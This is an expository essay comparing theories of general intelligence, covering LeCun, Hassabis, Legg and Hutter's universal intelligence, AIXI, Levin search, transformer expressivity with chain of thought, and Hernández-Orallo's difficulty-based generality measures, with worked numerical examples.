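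The other reason concerns planning, which the authors think makes up much of what people mean by being able to do anything. Suppose a panel has 50 switches. A switch can be turned on only when all the lower-numbered ones are on, and turning it on turns those off again. Getting from all off to all on takes 2<sup>50</sup> − 1 actions, or about 13 days at a billion actions per second. If turning on a switch left the others alone, 50 actions would be enough. So a planner that only has to handle actions that never undo earlier progress can be much faster than one that has to handle every kind of action.

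LeCun tells Manyika that the pioneers of AI ran into this in the 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the idea that a program can solve any problem by searching through candidate solutions if it can check them. They didn't realise that the search usually takes far too long. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes, and checking them all at a billion per second would take almost two years.

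These are worst cases, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is often possible in practice. They conclude that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little compute, which seems right. But the computation saved in the switch example comes from a feature of the actions, and tasks in very different fields could share that feature. The example is therefore a good reason to exploit structure where it exists, but a weaker reason to build a separate system for each field.

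### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

One could object that LeCun is only disputing a word. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that he denies AGI exists but expects machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI. The 2026 paper argues that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they may settle for imitating humans, which the authors consider far too limited a goal.

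They therefore ask three things of a definition. Its goal has to be possible in theory, it has to use "general" consistently, and it has to come with a way to measure progress. They find that the popular definitions of AGI all fail:

- *Infeasible.* Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and include every computable one. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks at human level or above. The authors object that no finite system could perform well on so much.
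- *Inconsistent.* Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and Hassabis for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. The authors object that humans aren't general, and that "cognitive" also leaves out physical tasks. They reject François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, because Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.
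- *Unmeasurable.* OpenAI asks for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The authors object that the list of tests would never stop growing.

The authors are too quick to call these definitions infeasible. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, so a system can improve its score without doing well everywhere, and Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks rather than all of them. The criteria themselves have a bigger problem. The authors reject a definition as infeasible if it covers every task and as inconsistent if it covers fewer, so no definition of general intelligence could pass both tests. That result is fair if "general" means "able to do everything", but people who call humans general don't use the word that way.

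In place of AGI, the authors propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills. The system doesn't need to have all of these skills at once, since it could learn one task, drop it and learn another. The authors hope this answers the objection that such a system is infeasible.

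The requirement that tasks outside the human domain have *utility* is meant to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. The authors leave utility undefined, mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, and say the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it makes a large difference to their measure. Suppose one system needs an hour to learn a protein-folding task and 100 hours to learn to fold laundry, and another needs 20 hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, the average is 50.5 hours for the first system and 20 for the second. If protein folding gets 90% of the weight, the first system's average drops to 10.9 hours, which is lower than the second's.

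Measuring learning speed also requires other rules. A system that already knows a task needs no time to learn it, so someone has to decide which tasks count as new, how well the system must do them and how much computing power it may use. Someone also has to choose which tasks to test. Nobody can test them all, so SAI faces the same objection that the authors raise against OpenAI's definition. Testing a sample of tasks would be a reasonable answer, but OpenAI could give the same answer.

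"Any task humans can do" is also a broader scope than most economically valuable work, and the system must exceed humans at these tasks rather than match them. The authors call this specialisation because the system adapts to one task at a time. But a single learner that could adapt to all of these tasks would have a very wide range, even if each skill it produced were narrow. They acknowledge that specialising in many tasks requires *generic* knowledge, which they hope systems can acquire through self-supervised learning, or learning by predicting parts of their own data. The learner therefore seems to have the generality that the authors reject in the finished skills.

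They make one empirical prediction, which is that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry won't fold proteins as well as a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one task. They add an exception for systems that specialise internally, for example by sending different tasks to different parts of the network. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a broad system matched the specialist, they could say that it must contain a specialist. To rule that out, they would need to say in advance what internal specialisation looks like and how it differs from ordinary learning.

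### Intelligence as a property of an agent in its context

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that LeCun is mistaken to treat intelligence as something that an agent has. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, meaning that the agent would succeed under suitable conditions, even if it isn't doing the task now. The disposition comes in degrees, above some minimum. A rock falls below that minimum for tennis because it has no potential to play, so it doesn't count as even a terrible player.

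They argue that an agent's performance generally changes with its context, which includes its surroundings, other agents, language and tools, so the disposition must belong to the agent and the context together. They illustrate this with a battery, a wire and a socket. When properly connected, these will light any bulb screwed into the socket. Neither the battery alone nor any two of the parts can do this, so only the whole has the disposition to light bulbs.

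LeCun's example of a brain with unlimited paper supports this view. Without the paper, the person cannot carry out long programs, so on this account Turing completeness belongs to the person and the paper together. The same reasoning applies to a mathematician with a computer, or to anyone who relies on colleagues.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence depends on context, that it concerns particular tasks, and that different agents' intelligences have no common scale. The dependence on context is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether the disposition belongs to the agent alone or to the agent together with its context. A match needs oxygen to burn, but people still call the match flammable because they take the usual conditions for granted. Similarly, one can say that a person can do long division without mentioning that she needs a pencil.

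The conclusion that there is no common scale needs more support than this. If one agent solves every task that another solves in the same contexts, and a hundred more, it has the larger coverage even without a single scale of intelligence. When each agent solves tasks that the other can't, their ranking depends on how much each task counts. SAI avoids some of this problem by comparing a system with humans one task at a time. Anyone making that comparison still has to specify which tools each side may use, because a chess player with a $30 gadget plays much better than one without.

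## The view that a finite system can be general without being universal

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis responded on X to LeCun's podcast and called him "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder, Hassabis thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of tasks it learns from. He calls a system "general" if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and AI foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, meet this standard because both are "approximate Turing Machines".

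This is a claim about what is possible in principle. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis said current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He also uses LeCun's chess example to support the opposite conclusion. Magnus Carlsen unsurprisingly falls short of perfect play, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move. Hassabis is impressed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

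### What a universal machine can and can't do

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape to read from and write on. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of the machine to imitate. Such a machine is called *Turing universal*. It doesn't need new parts to run a new program, so its design doesn't limit which programs it can run.

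No finite device is universal in the strict sense, because its memory is limited. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2<sup>m</sup> states, so if it receives no further input, it must stop or start repeating itself within 2<sup>m</sup> steps. With 20 bits, that happens within about a million steps. This limit is presumably why Hassabis says "approximate", since a finite device behaves like a universal machine only until its memory runs out. Turing's result also doesn't guarantee that a computation will be fast, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that any ordinary time limit leaves some solvable problems out of reach.

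Running a program is also different from learning one, so Hassabis's wording goes further than Turing's result. Legg proved that for every predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step, even with unlimited time, memory and data. So no single learner can learn to predict every computable sequence.

The claim holds if "enough" can mean a different amount for each task. One of Legg's predictors runs every candidate program for a set number of steps before each guess. With a higher limit it learns more sequences, and for any computable sequence some limit is high enough. But someone has to choose the limit, and no choice works for every sequence. A more careful version of Hassabis's definition would therefore be that an architecture is general if, for each computable task, some amount of time, memory and data would let it learn that task.

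### A score over all environments

Hassabis's definition is all or nothing, so it can't show that one agent is more general than another. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a score that can. They call it universal intelligence, but "universal" here refers to the range of environments in the test, and a finite agent can have a high score. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

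$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- μ is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly at random.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is a weight that halves with every extra bit of description.

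In one example environment, the agent has two actions and earns a reward only when it has just switched from one to the other, so the best policy is to alternate. A simple learner that records which action earned a reward after each observation misses this pattern because it doesn't remember its own previous action. A version with a slightly longer memory finds the pattern and everything the simpler learner would find, so its score is generally higher.

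The weights allow a finite agent to do well. Legg and Hutter use a coding in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. As a simplified case, suppose that about 2<sup>k</sup>/(k(k+1)) environments have a complexity of k bits, and that each offers a total reward of 1. The environments of complexity k then have a combined weight of 1/(k(k+1)), and all those up to k have a combined weight of 1 − 1/(k+1).

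| Complexity | Number of environments | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 bits | 17 | 0.9 |
| Up to 99 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.99 |
| Up to 999 bits | 10<sup>295</sup> | 0.999 |

An agent that earns the full reward in the 17 simplest environments and nothing anywhere else scores 0.9. Yet it covers only about one in 10<sup>25</sup> of the environments up to 99 bits, and its share tends to zero as the limit rises. (Some very complex environments pay the full reward whatever the agent does. Every agent covers those, so they don't help to tell agents apart.)

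This is also how Legg and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch theorems, on which LeCun relies. The standard versions weight every environment equally, and the score doesn't. But the example also shows a weakness in the score, because 17 tiny environments are hardly a wide range. How serious this is depends on how much weight the simplest environments get, which varies with the reference machine that runs the programs.

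Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

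The score does rank broad agents above narrow ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. The simple learner with no memory of its own actions would be hopeless at chess but still scores higher. Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses. So a supporter of Hassabis can't assume that this measure would show brains to be extremely general.

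Legg and Hutter deliberately left the agent's resources out of the formula, so an agent scores the same whether it succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers. They also reject a rival definition that includes only problems solvable in polynomial time, arguing that an agent that found a way to solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent. Ignoring resources is reasonable in a definition of performance, but the score then doesn't measure what resources an agent needs to do well. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because K isn't computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

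### Levin search

If two methods might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both at half speed and stop as soon as one succeeds. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains *Levin search* as the same idea applied to all programs at once. Because there are infinitely many programs, they can't all get equal shares of the time, so a program of length L gets a share of 2<sup>−L</sup>.

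Hernández-Orallo describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program of up to i bits runs for 2<sup>i−L</sup> steps, where L is the program's length in bits, and the whole phase takes at most about 2<sup>i</sup> steps. If a 20-bit program can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, including the time to check the answer, the search succeeds by the end of phase 30, when that program gets 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 steps. All 30 phases take fewer than 2<sup>31</sup> steps, or about two seconds at a billion steps per second.

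In general, the search takes about 2<sup>L</sup> times as long as running the solution and checking its answer. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that this factor may be huge but doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Finding a 20-bit program takes roughly a million times as long as running it and checking its answer, whether that takes a thousand steps or a billion. For large enough problems, Levin search therefore beats any method whose running time grows faster than that of the best program, even though Levin search uses no knowledge of the subject.

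The search has to be able to check answers quickly, because most programs print nonsense or never stop. This requirement is a serious obstacle for some problems. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the example of multiplying two large matrices, where checking a proposed result took about as long as computing it by the best method then known.

Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs instead of checking answers. It spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, 10% computing those limits, and 80% running the program with the shortest limit found so far. If the limits are quick to compute, the algorithm ends up at most about five times slower than the fastest program for which such a proof exists.

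In addition to the factor of five, there is a one-off overhead, and Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous". For a proof of P bits, his formula gives about 40 × 2<sup>P+1</sup> × P<sup>2</sup> steps, times a constant. Even if that constant is only 1, a proof of 1,000 bits requires about 10<sup>309</sup> steps.

### AIXI and AIXItl

Levin search needs somebody to state the problem, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to work out what the problem is. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an ideal agent for this, *AIXI*. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

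For example, suppose there are only two environments, one that takes 10 bits to describe and one that takes 12. Their weights are 2<sup>−10</sup> and 2<sup>−12</sup>, so the first is four times as likely, and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If action A leads to a total reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second, its expected reward is 0.4. If action B leads to 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in the second, its expected reward is 0.42, so AIXI chooses B.

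Hutter expects that AIXI could learn chess from wins and losses alone, over many games. It would lose every game at first, often by trying illegal moves. If illegal moves ended the game at once, AIXI would soon learn to avoid them. It would then learn to delay defeat, discover what counts as winning, and eventually beat every grandmaster. The same agent could start on a different game without changes to its design.

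No agent has a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory behind AIXI. But AIXI isn't computable, so no machine can run it.

*AIXItl* is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates its future reward. AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate this reward. It then takes the action proposed by the accepted program with the highest estimate. By Hutter's definition of intelligence, no program that meets these conditions is more intelligent than AIXItl.

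AIXItl takes about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps per action. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* adds a one-off search for the proofs, which takes a number of steps that also grows exponentially with their length. With l = 100 bits and t = 1,000 steps, a single action takes 1.3 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps. A computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers, would need 40 million years. A 100-bit program is short, about as long as a 12-letter word. To act once per second on that computer with t still at 1,000, AIXItl could consider only programs of up to 49 bits.

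### Whether anyone can afford it

One can object that this generality is useless, because nobody will ever have enough time and memory to use it. LeCun can grant that a brain with unlimited paper has it, because very simple devices with unlimited storage have it too. *The New AI* presents universal search favorably but notes that the constant factor in Levin search and the constant added runtime in Hutter's algorithm may make such methods infeasible in practice. The objection succeeds against the view that being able to learn something in principle is enough. If brains are more general than other devices, it must be because of what they can learn with the time and memory they actually have.

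The reply is that a search takes this much computation only when the agent starts from nothing. Suppose the solution to a problem is a 60-bit program. A blind search must try about 2<sup>60</sup>, or 10<sup>18</sup>, candidates. If the agent can find the program in three 20-bit pieces, checking each before going on to the next, it needs to try only about three million. A child who learns to count, then to add, then to multiply saves effort in this way. The saving disappears if the agent can check only the finished program.

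Writing saves even more computation, because copying a solution takes far less than finding it. Someone who finds the 60-bit program after 2<sup>60</sup> attempts can write it down, and the next person has to read only 60 bits. Other people discovered most of what any educated person can do. Someone using a tool such as a calculator doesn't even have to carry out the program.

A person also doesn't need to have every skill at once to be general. At 1,000 hours per skill, fifty years of waking life is enough time to learn roughly 250 to 300 skills. That is a small part of what people do for work or pleasure, but the same person could have learned a completely different set. When Hassabis calls people general, he is counting the skills they could have learned.

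Even these are a vanishingly small share of all possible tasks, because the counting bound applies to instructions as well as memory. So the reply doesn't refute LeCun's count, but it does support the weaker claim that the tasks within a person's reach are of many different kinds, including kinds nobody had thought of when the person was born.

Chess, science and the 747 are good evidence for that claim, since evolution can't have prepared anyone's brain for aircraft design. They are weaker evidence that brains could learn anything, because a list of human achievements includes only the tasks people managed and can't show how many they would have failed at. The 747 was also the work of thousands of people rather than one brain. They used drawings, wind tunnels and computers, and on Barack and Jaegle's account the ability to design it belonged to the people and their tools together.

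### Transformers with and without intermediate steps

The effect of having somewhere to write is clearest in transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, because theorists can calculate it. A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a fixed number of layers to produce one more token. It has to produce its answer in a single pass unless it first writes intermediate tokens, called a *chain of thought*, which it can read back on later passes.

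The parity rule puts strings with an odd number of 1s in the red bin. After reading each bit, a network could write 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 0110100111 it would write 0100111010, which ends in 0, so the string belongs in the blue bin. Each step needs only the last digit written and the next bit of the string. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) cites a 2020 proof that some kinds of transformer can't compute parity for inputs of every length in a single pass.

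Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what transformers can do with different numbers of steps. These are the main results for an input of n tokens, for idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with n:

| Intermediate steps | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About n | All problems solvable in linear time, none that need much more than n<sup>2</sup> time |
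| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. It contains multiplication and sorting. Nobody has proved that it is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, though a conjecture that would imply this is widely believed, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

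The last two rows depend on using the written tokens as a tape. Each token records one step of the Turing machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the network adds up all the moves so far to locate the machine. It then finds the last step at which the machine was in the same place and reads what it wrote there. The network can reconstruct any part of the tape this way, so it doesn't store the tape itself.

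A transformer can imitate a universal machine in this way. A single network of fixed size could therefore run any program it receives as input, if it could write without limit. This is the most precise version available of Hassabis's claim that foundation models are approximate Turing machines.

Le and colleagues show that transformers can keep solving more problems as they are given more steps. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least the input length n, and any ε above zero, transformers with about r(n)<sup>1+ε</sup> steps can solve problems that transformers with about r(n) steps can't. For example, some problems can be solved in about n<sup>2.02</sup> steps but not in about n<sup>2</sup>. For an input of a million tokens, that is only about 1.3 times as many steps, although the theorem describes what happens as n grows and doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular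 length.

Le and colleagues start from known results about how many steps transformers and Turing machines need to imitate each other. These imply that a transformer can solve more problems in t<sup>9</sup> steps than in t. They don't use diagonalisation, the usual method of proof, because it isn't clear what it would mean for one transformer to run another. To show that smaller increases in steps also help, they add meaningless symbols to the input. A longer input allows the network more steps, so if two neighbouring step limits let it solve exactly the same problems, this padding would make the next limit equal as well, and so on up to t<sup>9</sup>. The network could then solve no more problems in t<sup>9</sup> steps than in t, which contradicts the starting result.

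A network can also get more steps by sending its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without producing any text. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work showed that such looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. So some of the gain from a chain of thought comes from the extra steps rather than the written record.

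These theorems are about what a transformer could do with the right settings. They don't show that training would find those settings, or that one network would be good at choosing which program to run. Real models also have a limited context window, which is the number of tokens they can read at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. A longer record has to go into an outside file, and the network has to find the right part of it.

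Long chains of thought also take a lot of compute, because the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A thousand tokens require about 500,000 comparisons, and a million require about 500 billion.

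## The view that generality means covering tasks up to a level of difficulty

A pocket calculator can't multiply numbers too long for it, but most people would still call it general at multiplication. They wouldn't say that of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, use this example to argue that generality depends on which tasks a system fails. A system that fails only the hard tasks has reached the limit of its resources, while one that fails some easy tasks but solves harder ones has probably specialised.

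José Hernández-Orallo, whose definitions of acceptable policies and task difficulty appeared earlier, has built a theory of general intelligence on this idea. In his theory, an agent with limited resources is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. In his 2018 talk *Diversity Unites In Intelligence*, he rejected the usual definition of general intelligence as competence at a wide range of cognitive tasks, because no system with limited resources can be competent at such tasks at every level of difficulty.

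This definition is compatible with LeCun's count, since even a fully general agent may cover only a vanishingly small share of all possible tasks. Unlike Hassabis's definition, it is based on what an agent achieves with the resources it has. It also separates generality from ability. A system that could do simple tasks of every kind, but no harder ones, would be what Hernández-Orallo calls a "baby AGI" or "limited AGI".

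### The C-test

The theory grew out of the *C-test*, an intelligence test that Hernández-Orallo published in 2000. The test-taker has to continue a series of letters. One series begins a, d, g, j and continues with m, because each letter is three places after the last. Another begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x and continues with g, because it alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g). *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) explains that the difficulty of a series is derived from its Kt complexity, a measure due to Levin, so the designer can grade a series without trying it on anyone. The first example has difficulty 9 and the second 12.

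For an agent π and a test with N series at each difficulty from 1 to H, the score is

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h}) \right)$$

Hit is 1 if the agent continues the series correctly and 0 otherwise, so the part in brackets is the agent's success rate at difficulty h. The exponent e determines how much more the harder series count. If e is 0, every difficulty counts equally.

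Suppose the series range in difficulty from 1 to 10. One person solves every series up to 6 and none above, and another solves only those from 7 to 10. The first person scores higher when e = 0 (6 against 4), but the second scores higher when e = 1 (34 against 21). The test's designer therefore has to decide whether failing easy series matters more than solving hard ones.

Grading the series takes a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, quotes Legg and Veness's complaint that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. He replies that this work is done only once, before the test is given, and that psychologists also put most of their effort into choosing good questions. This is a fair answer for short series, but the search grows exponentially with program length, so doing it only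 once doesn't help with very complex ones.

### Why not weight tasks by their simplicity?

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence also adds up an agent's results over tasks of different complexity. Some researchers see it as the C-test extended from letter series to environments that respond to the agent. Hernández-Orallo disagrees, because in a letter series the shortest program that generates the series is both the description of the task and its solution, since an agent that has the program can continue the series.

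An interactive task can be easy even when its environment is complex. For example, a game might have hundreds of pages of rules and still be easy to win by pressing the same button every time. The reverse, a simple environment that poses a hard task, is less of a problem because an environment's complexity puts a rough upper limit on how complex an acceptable policy needs to be. Hernández-Orallo concludes that difficulty should depend on the policy, while Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the environment.

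He has three further objections to those weights, which halve with each extra bit of an environment's description:

- They concentrate on very few environments. In the example in the previous section, the 17 simplest environments had 90% of the total weight.
- They depend heavily on the reference machine. If a different machine adds 10 bits to a program's length, a complexity of 200 becomes 210, a change of 5%. But the environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024. The simplest environments, which matter most, are also those whose order is easiest to change in this way. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls the formula a "metadefinition", which can lead to almost any performance measure depending on the machine.
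- They make simple tasks count for more than complex ones. He thinks that most people would want harder tasks to count for at least as much, so that an agent that copes with everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as one that stops at 10.

### Policy-general intelligence

His alternative starts with difficulty, which he defines for this purpose as the length of the shortest acceptable policy. An agent's *policy-general intelligence* is its chance of solving a task chosen as follows:

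1. Choose a difficulty, with equal chances for each one in some range.
2. Choose a policy of that length, again with equal chances.
3. Choose a task for which that policy is acceptable, giving simpler tasks a higher chance.

Simplicity still affects the choice of tasks, but only in the last step. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?*, describes this as measuring the diversity of an agent's solutions, whereas universal intelligence measures the diversity of the tasks the agent can handle.

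An agent's score can differ greatly depending on whether tasks or policies count equally. Suppose there are 100 equally complex tasks of the same difficulty, and four policies of the right length. One policy solves 97 of the tasks, and the others each solve a different one of the remaining three. An agent that knows only the first policy scores 97% when tasks count equally and 25% when policies do. An agent that knows only the other three scores 3% by tasks and 75% by policies.

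If the 97 tasks are minor variations on one puzzle, the second way of counting seems better, since it stops an agent from looking general by repeating one trick. But if they are different situations that need the same response, an agent that handles all of them is arguably more useful. The method therefore assumes that solutions of equal length matter equally, instead of choosing which tasks matter.

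According to the 2014 note, the third step also needs a restriction, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. Every policy is acceptable in these environments, so they would turn up at every difficulty. One solution is to allow only tasks for which no shorter policy is acceptable. The note also describes a simpler method that avoids the problem, and Hernández-Orallo calls it more natural there. The designer chooses a difficulty and then directly chooses a task of that difficulty, with simpler tasks more likely to be chosen. Environments that always give the full reward then have the lowest difficulty, and those that never do have infinite difficulty, so the designer can leave both out.

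### A limit on how far an agent can reach

When difficulty is defined as policy length, an agent whose program is 80 bits long can't solve any task with a difficulty above 80. If it solved one, its program would be an acceptable policy for that task, so the task's difficulty would be at most 80. The sum of an agent's success rates over all difficulties is therefore always finite, even if hard tasks count as much as easy ones.

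This view also settles a question that Hernández-Orallo raises in his 2017 chapter on general intelligence, which is whether one system could solve every solvable problem. He recalls that Ramon Llull tried to devise an art that could do this around 1300. If solvable tasks exist at every level of difficulty, no single finite policy can be acceptable for all of them.

But program length alone doesn't account for running time. Levin search is a short program that will eventually solve any problem whose answers it can check, so by this definition all such problems would be easy. Kt avoids this because it also counts running time, which is enormous for Levin search. But with Kt, an agent's length no longer limits the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, since a short program that runs for long enough can solve tasks with a very high Kt. Hernández-Orallo notes that capping the number of steps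 brings the limit back. With a cap of a billion steps, about 2<sup>30</sup>, an 80-bit agent can't solve anything with a Kt above 110.

In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it. If luck affects the result, one success is weak evidence that a policy is acceptable, so the agent has to repeat the task. Testing each candidate policy 1,000 times instead of once raises the difficulty by about 10.

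### Capability and spread

Variance in an agent's scores across tasks doesn't work as a measure of its generality, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. Variance is low if an agent does about equally well at everything, but it also depends on how high the scores are. An agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks has a variance of about 0.19, while one that scores exactly twice as high on every task (6, 6, 4 and 6) has a variance of 0.75. If agents can only pass or fail, the variance depends entirely on the average score, so it adds no information.

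Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried measuring the variance separately at each difficulty and defining generality as the reciprocal of the sum. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite, as they intended. But an agent that solves only the hard tasks also has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite too.

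Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, fix this by taking into account where on the difficulty scale an agent's successes lie. They start from the *agent characteristic curve*, a plot of the agent's success rate ψ(h) against difficulty h. *Capability* is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

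An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability, Ψ, of 5. Unlike average performance, capability doesn't depend on how many tasks of each difficulty are in the test. Suppose a test has ten levels with ten tasks each, and an agent solves everything in the first five levels. Its average is 50%. Adding 900 more tasks from the first level raises the average to 95% but leaves capability at 5.

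The next quantity, M, gives successes on harder tasks more weight:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh$$

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For a given capability, M is as small as possible when all the successes are on the easiest tasks, and its value is then Ψ²/2. *Spread* measures how far M is above this minimum, and *generality* is its reciprocal:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

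The square root puts spread on the same scale as difficulty. The agents in this table all have a capability of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Tasks the agent solves | M | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| 90% up to 5, 10% above | 15 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Half at every level | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
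| None up to 5, all above | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column is for comparing tests with different difficulty scales. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, an agent with the same success rate at every level has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ). An agent that solves only the hardest tasks has twice that, which is the maximum. Normalised generality compares an agent's squared spread with these two values:

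$$\gamma = -\sqrt{\frac{S^2 - \Psi(q-\Psi)}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}}$$

For the first two agents in the table, the fraction is negative and has no real square root. The paper's stated range of −1 to 1 requires taking the root of the fraction's absolute value and then restoring its sign. Taking the root also exaggerates small differences. An agent that solves 60% of tasks up to difficulty 5 and 40% of those above it has a normalised generality of about 0.45, though it does only slightly better on the easy half. A value near 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an agent is close to solving all the easy tasks before the hard ones.

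### What the numbers mean

Suppose an agent solves every task up to difficulty 3 in one field and up to difficulty 7 in another, and both fields have the same number of tasks at each level. Its capability is 5, the average of the two limits, and its spread is 2, their standard deviation. The same rule applies to more fields if the agent has a clear limit in each. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues prove a similar result for a success rate that falls smoothly with difficulty. If the fall has the shape of a normal distribution, spread is that distribution's standard deviation.

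This is why the measure can detect specialisation without anyone first dividing the tasks into fields. If an agent neglects some kind of task, it will fail some easy tasks while solving harder ones, and its spread will go up. But the test has to include the neglected tasks. A calculator can have infinite generality on a test of multiplication and no ability at anything else. The measure also relies on the controversial assumption that the tasks share a common scale of difficulty.

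A stone solves no tasks, so its capability and spread are both 0. This makes its generality infinite, since there are no tasks below difficulty 0 for it to fail. Its normalised generality is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Generality therefore means little unless one also knows the agent's capability. By the 2021 measure, guessing at random doesn't make an agent general, because an agent that is right equally often at every difficulty has a normalised generality of 0. In 2016, Hernández-Orallo had described a random agent as completely general but not intelligent.

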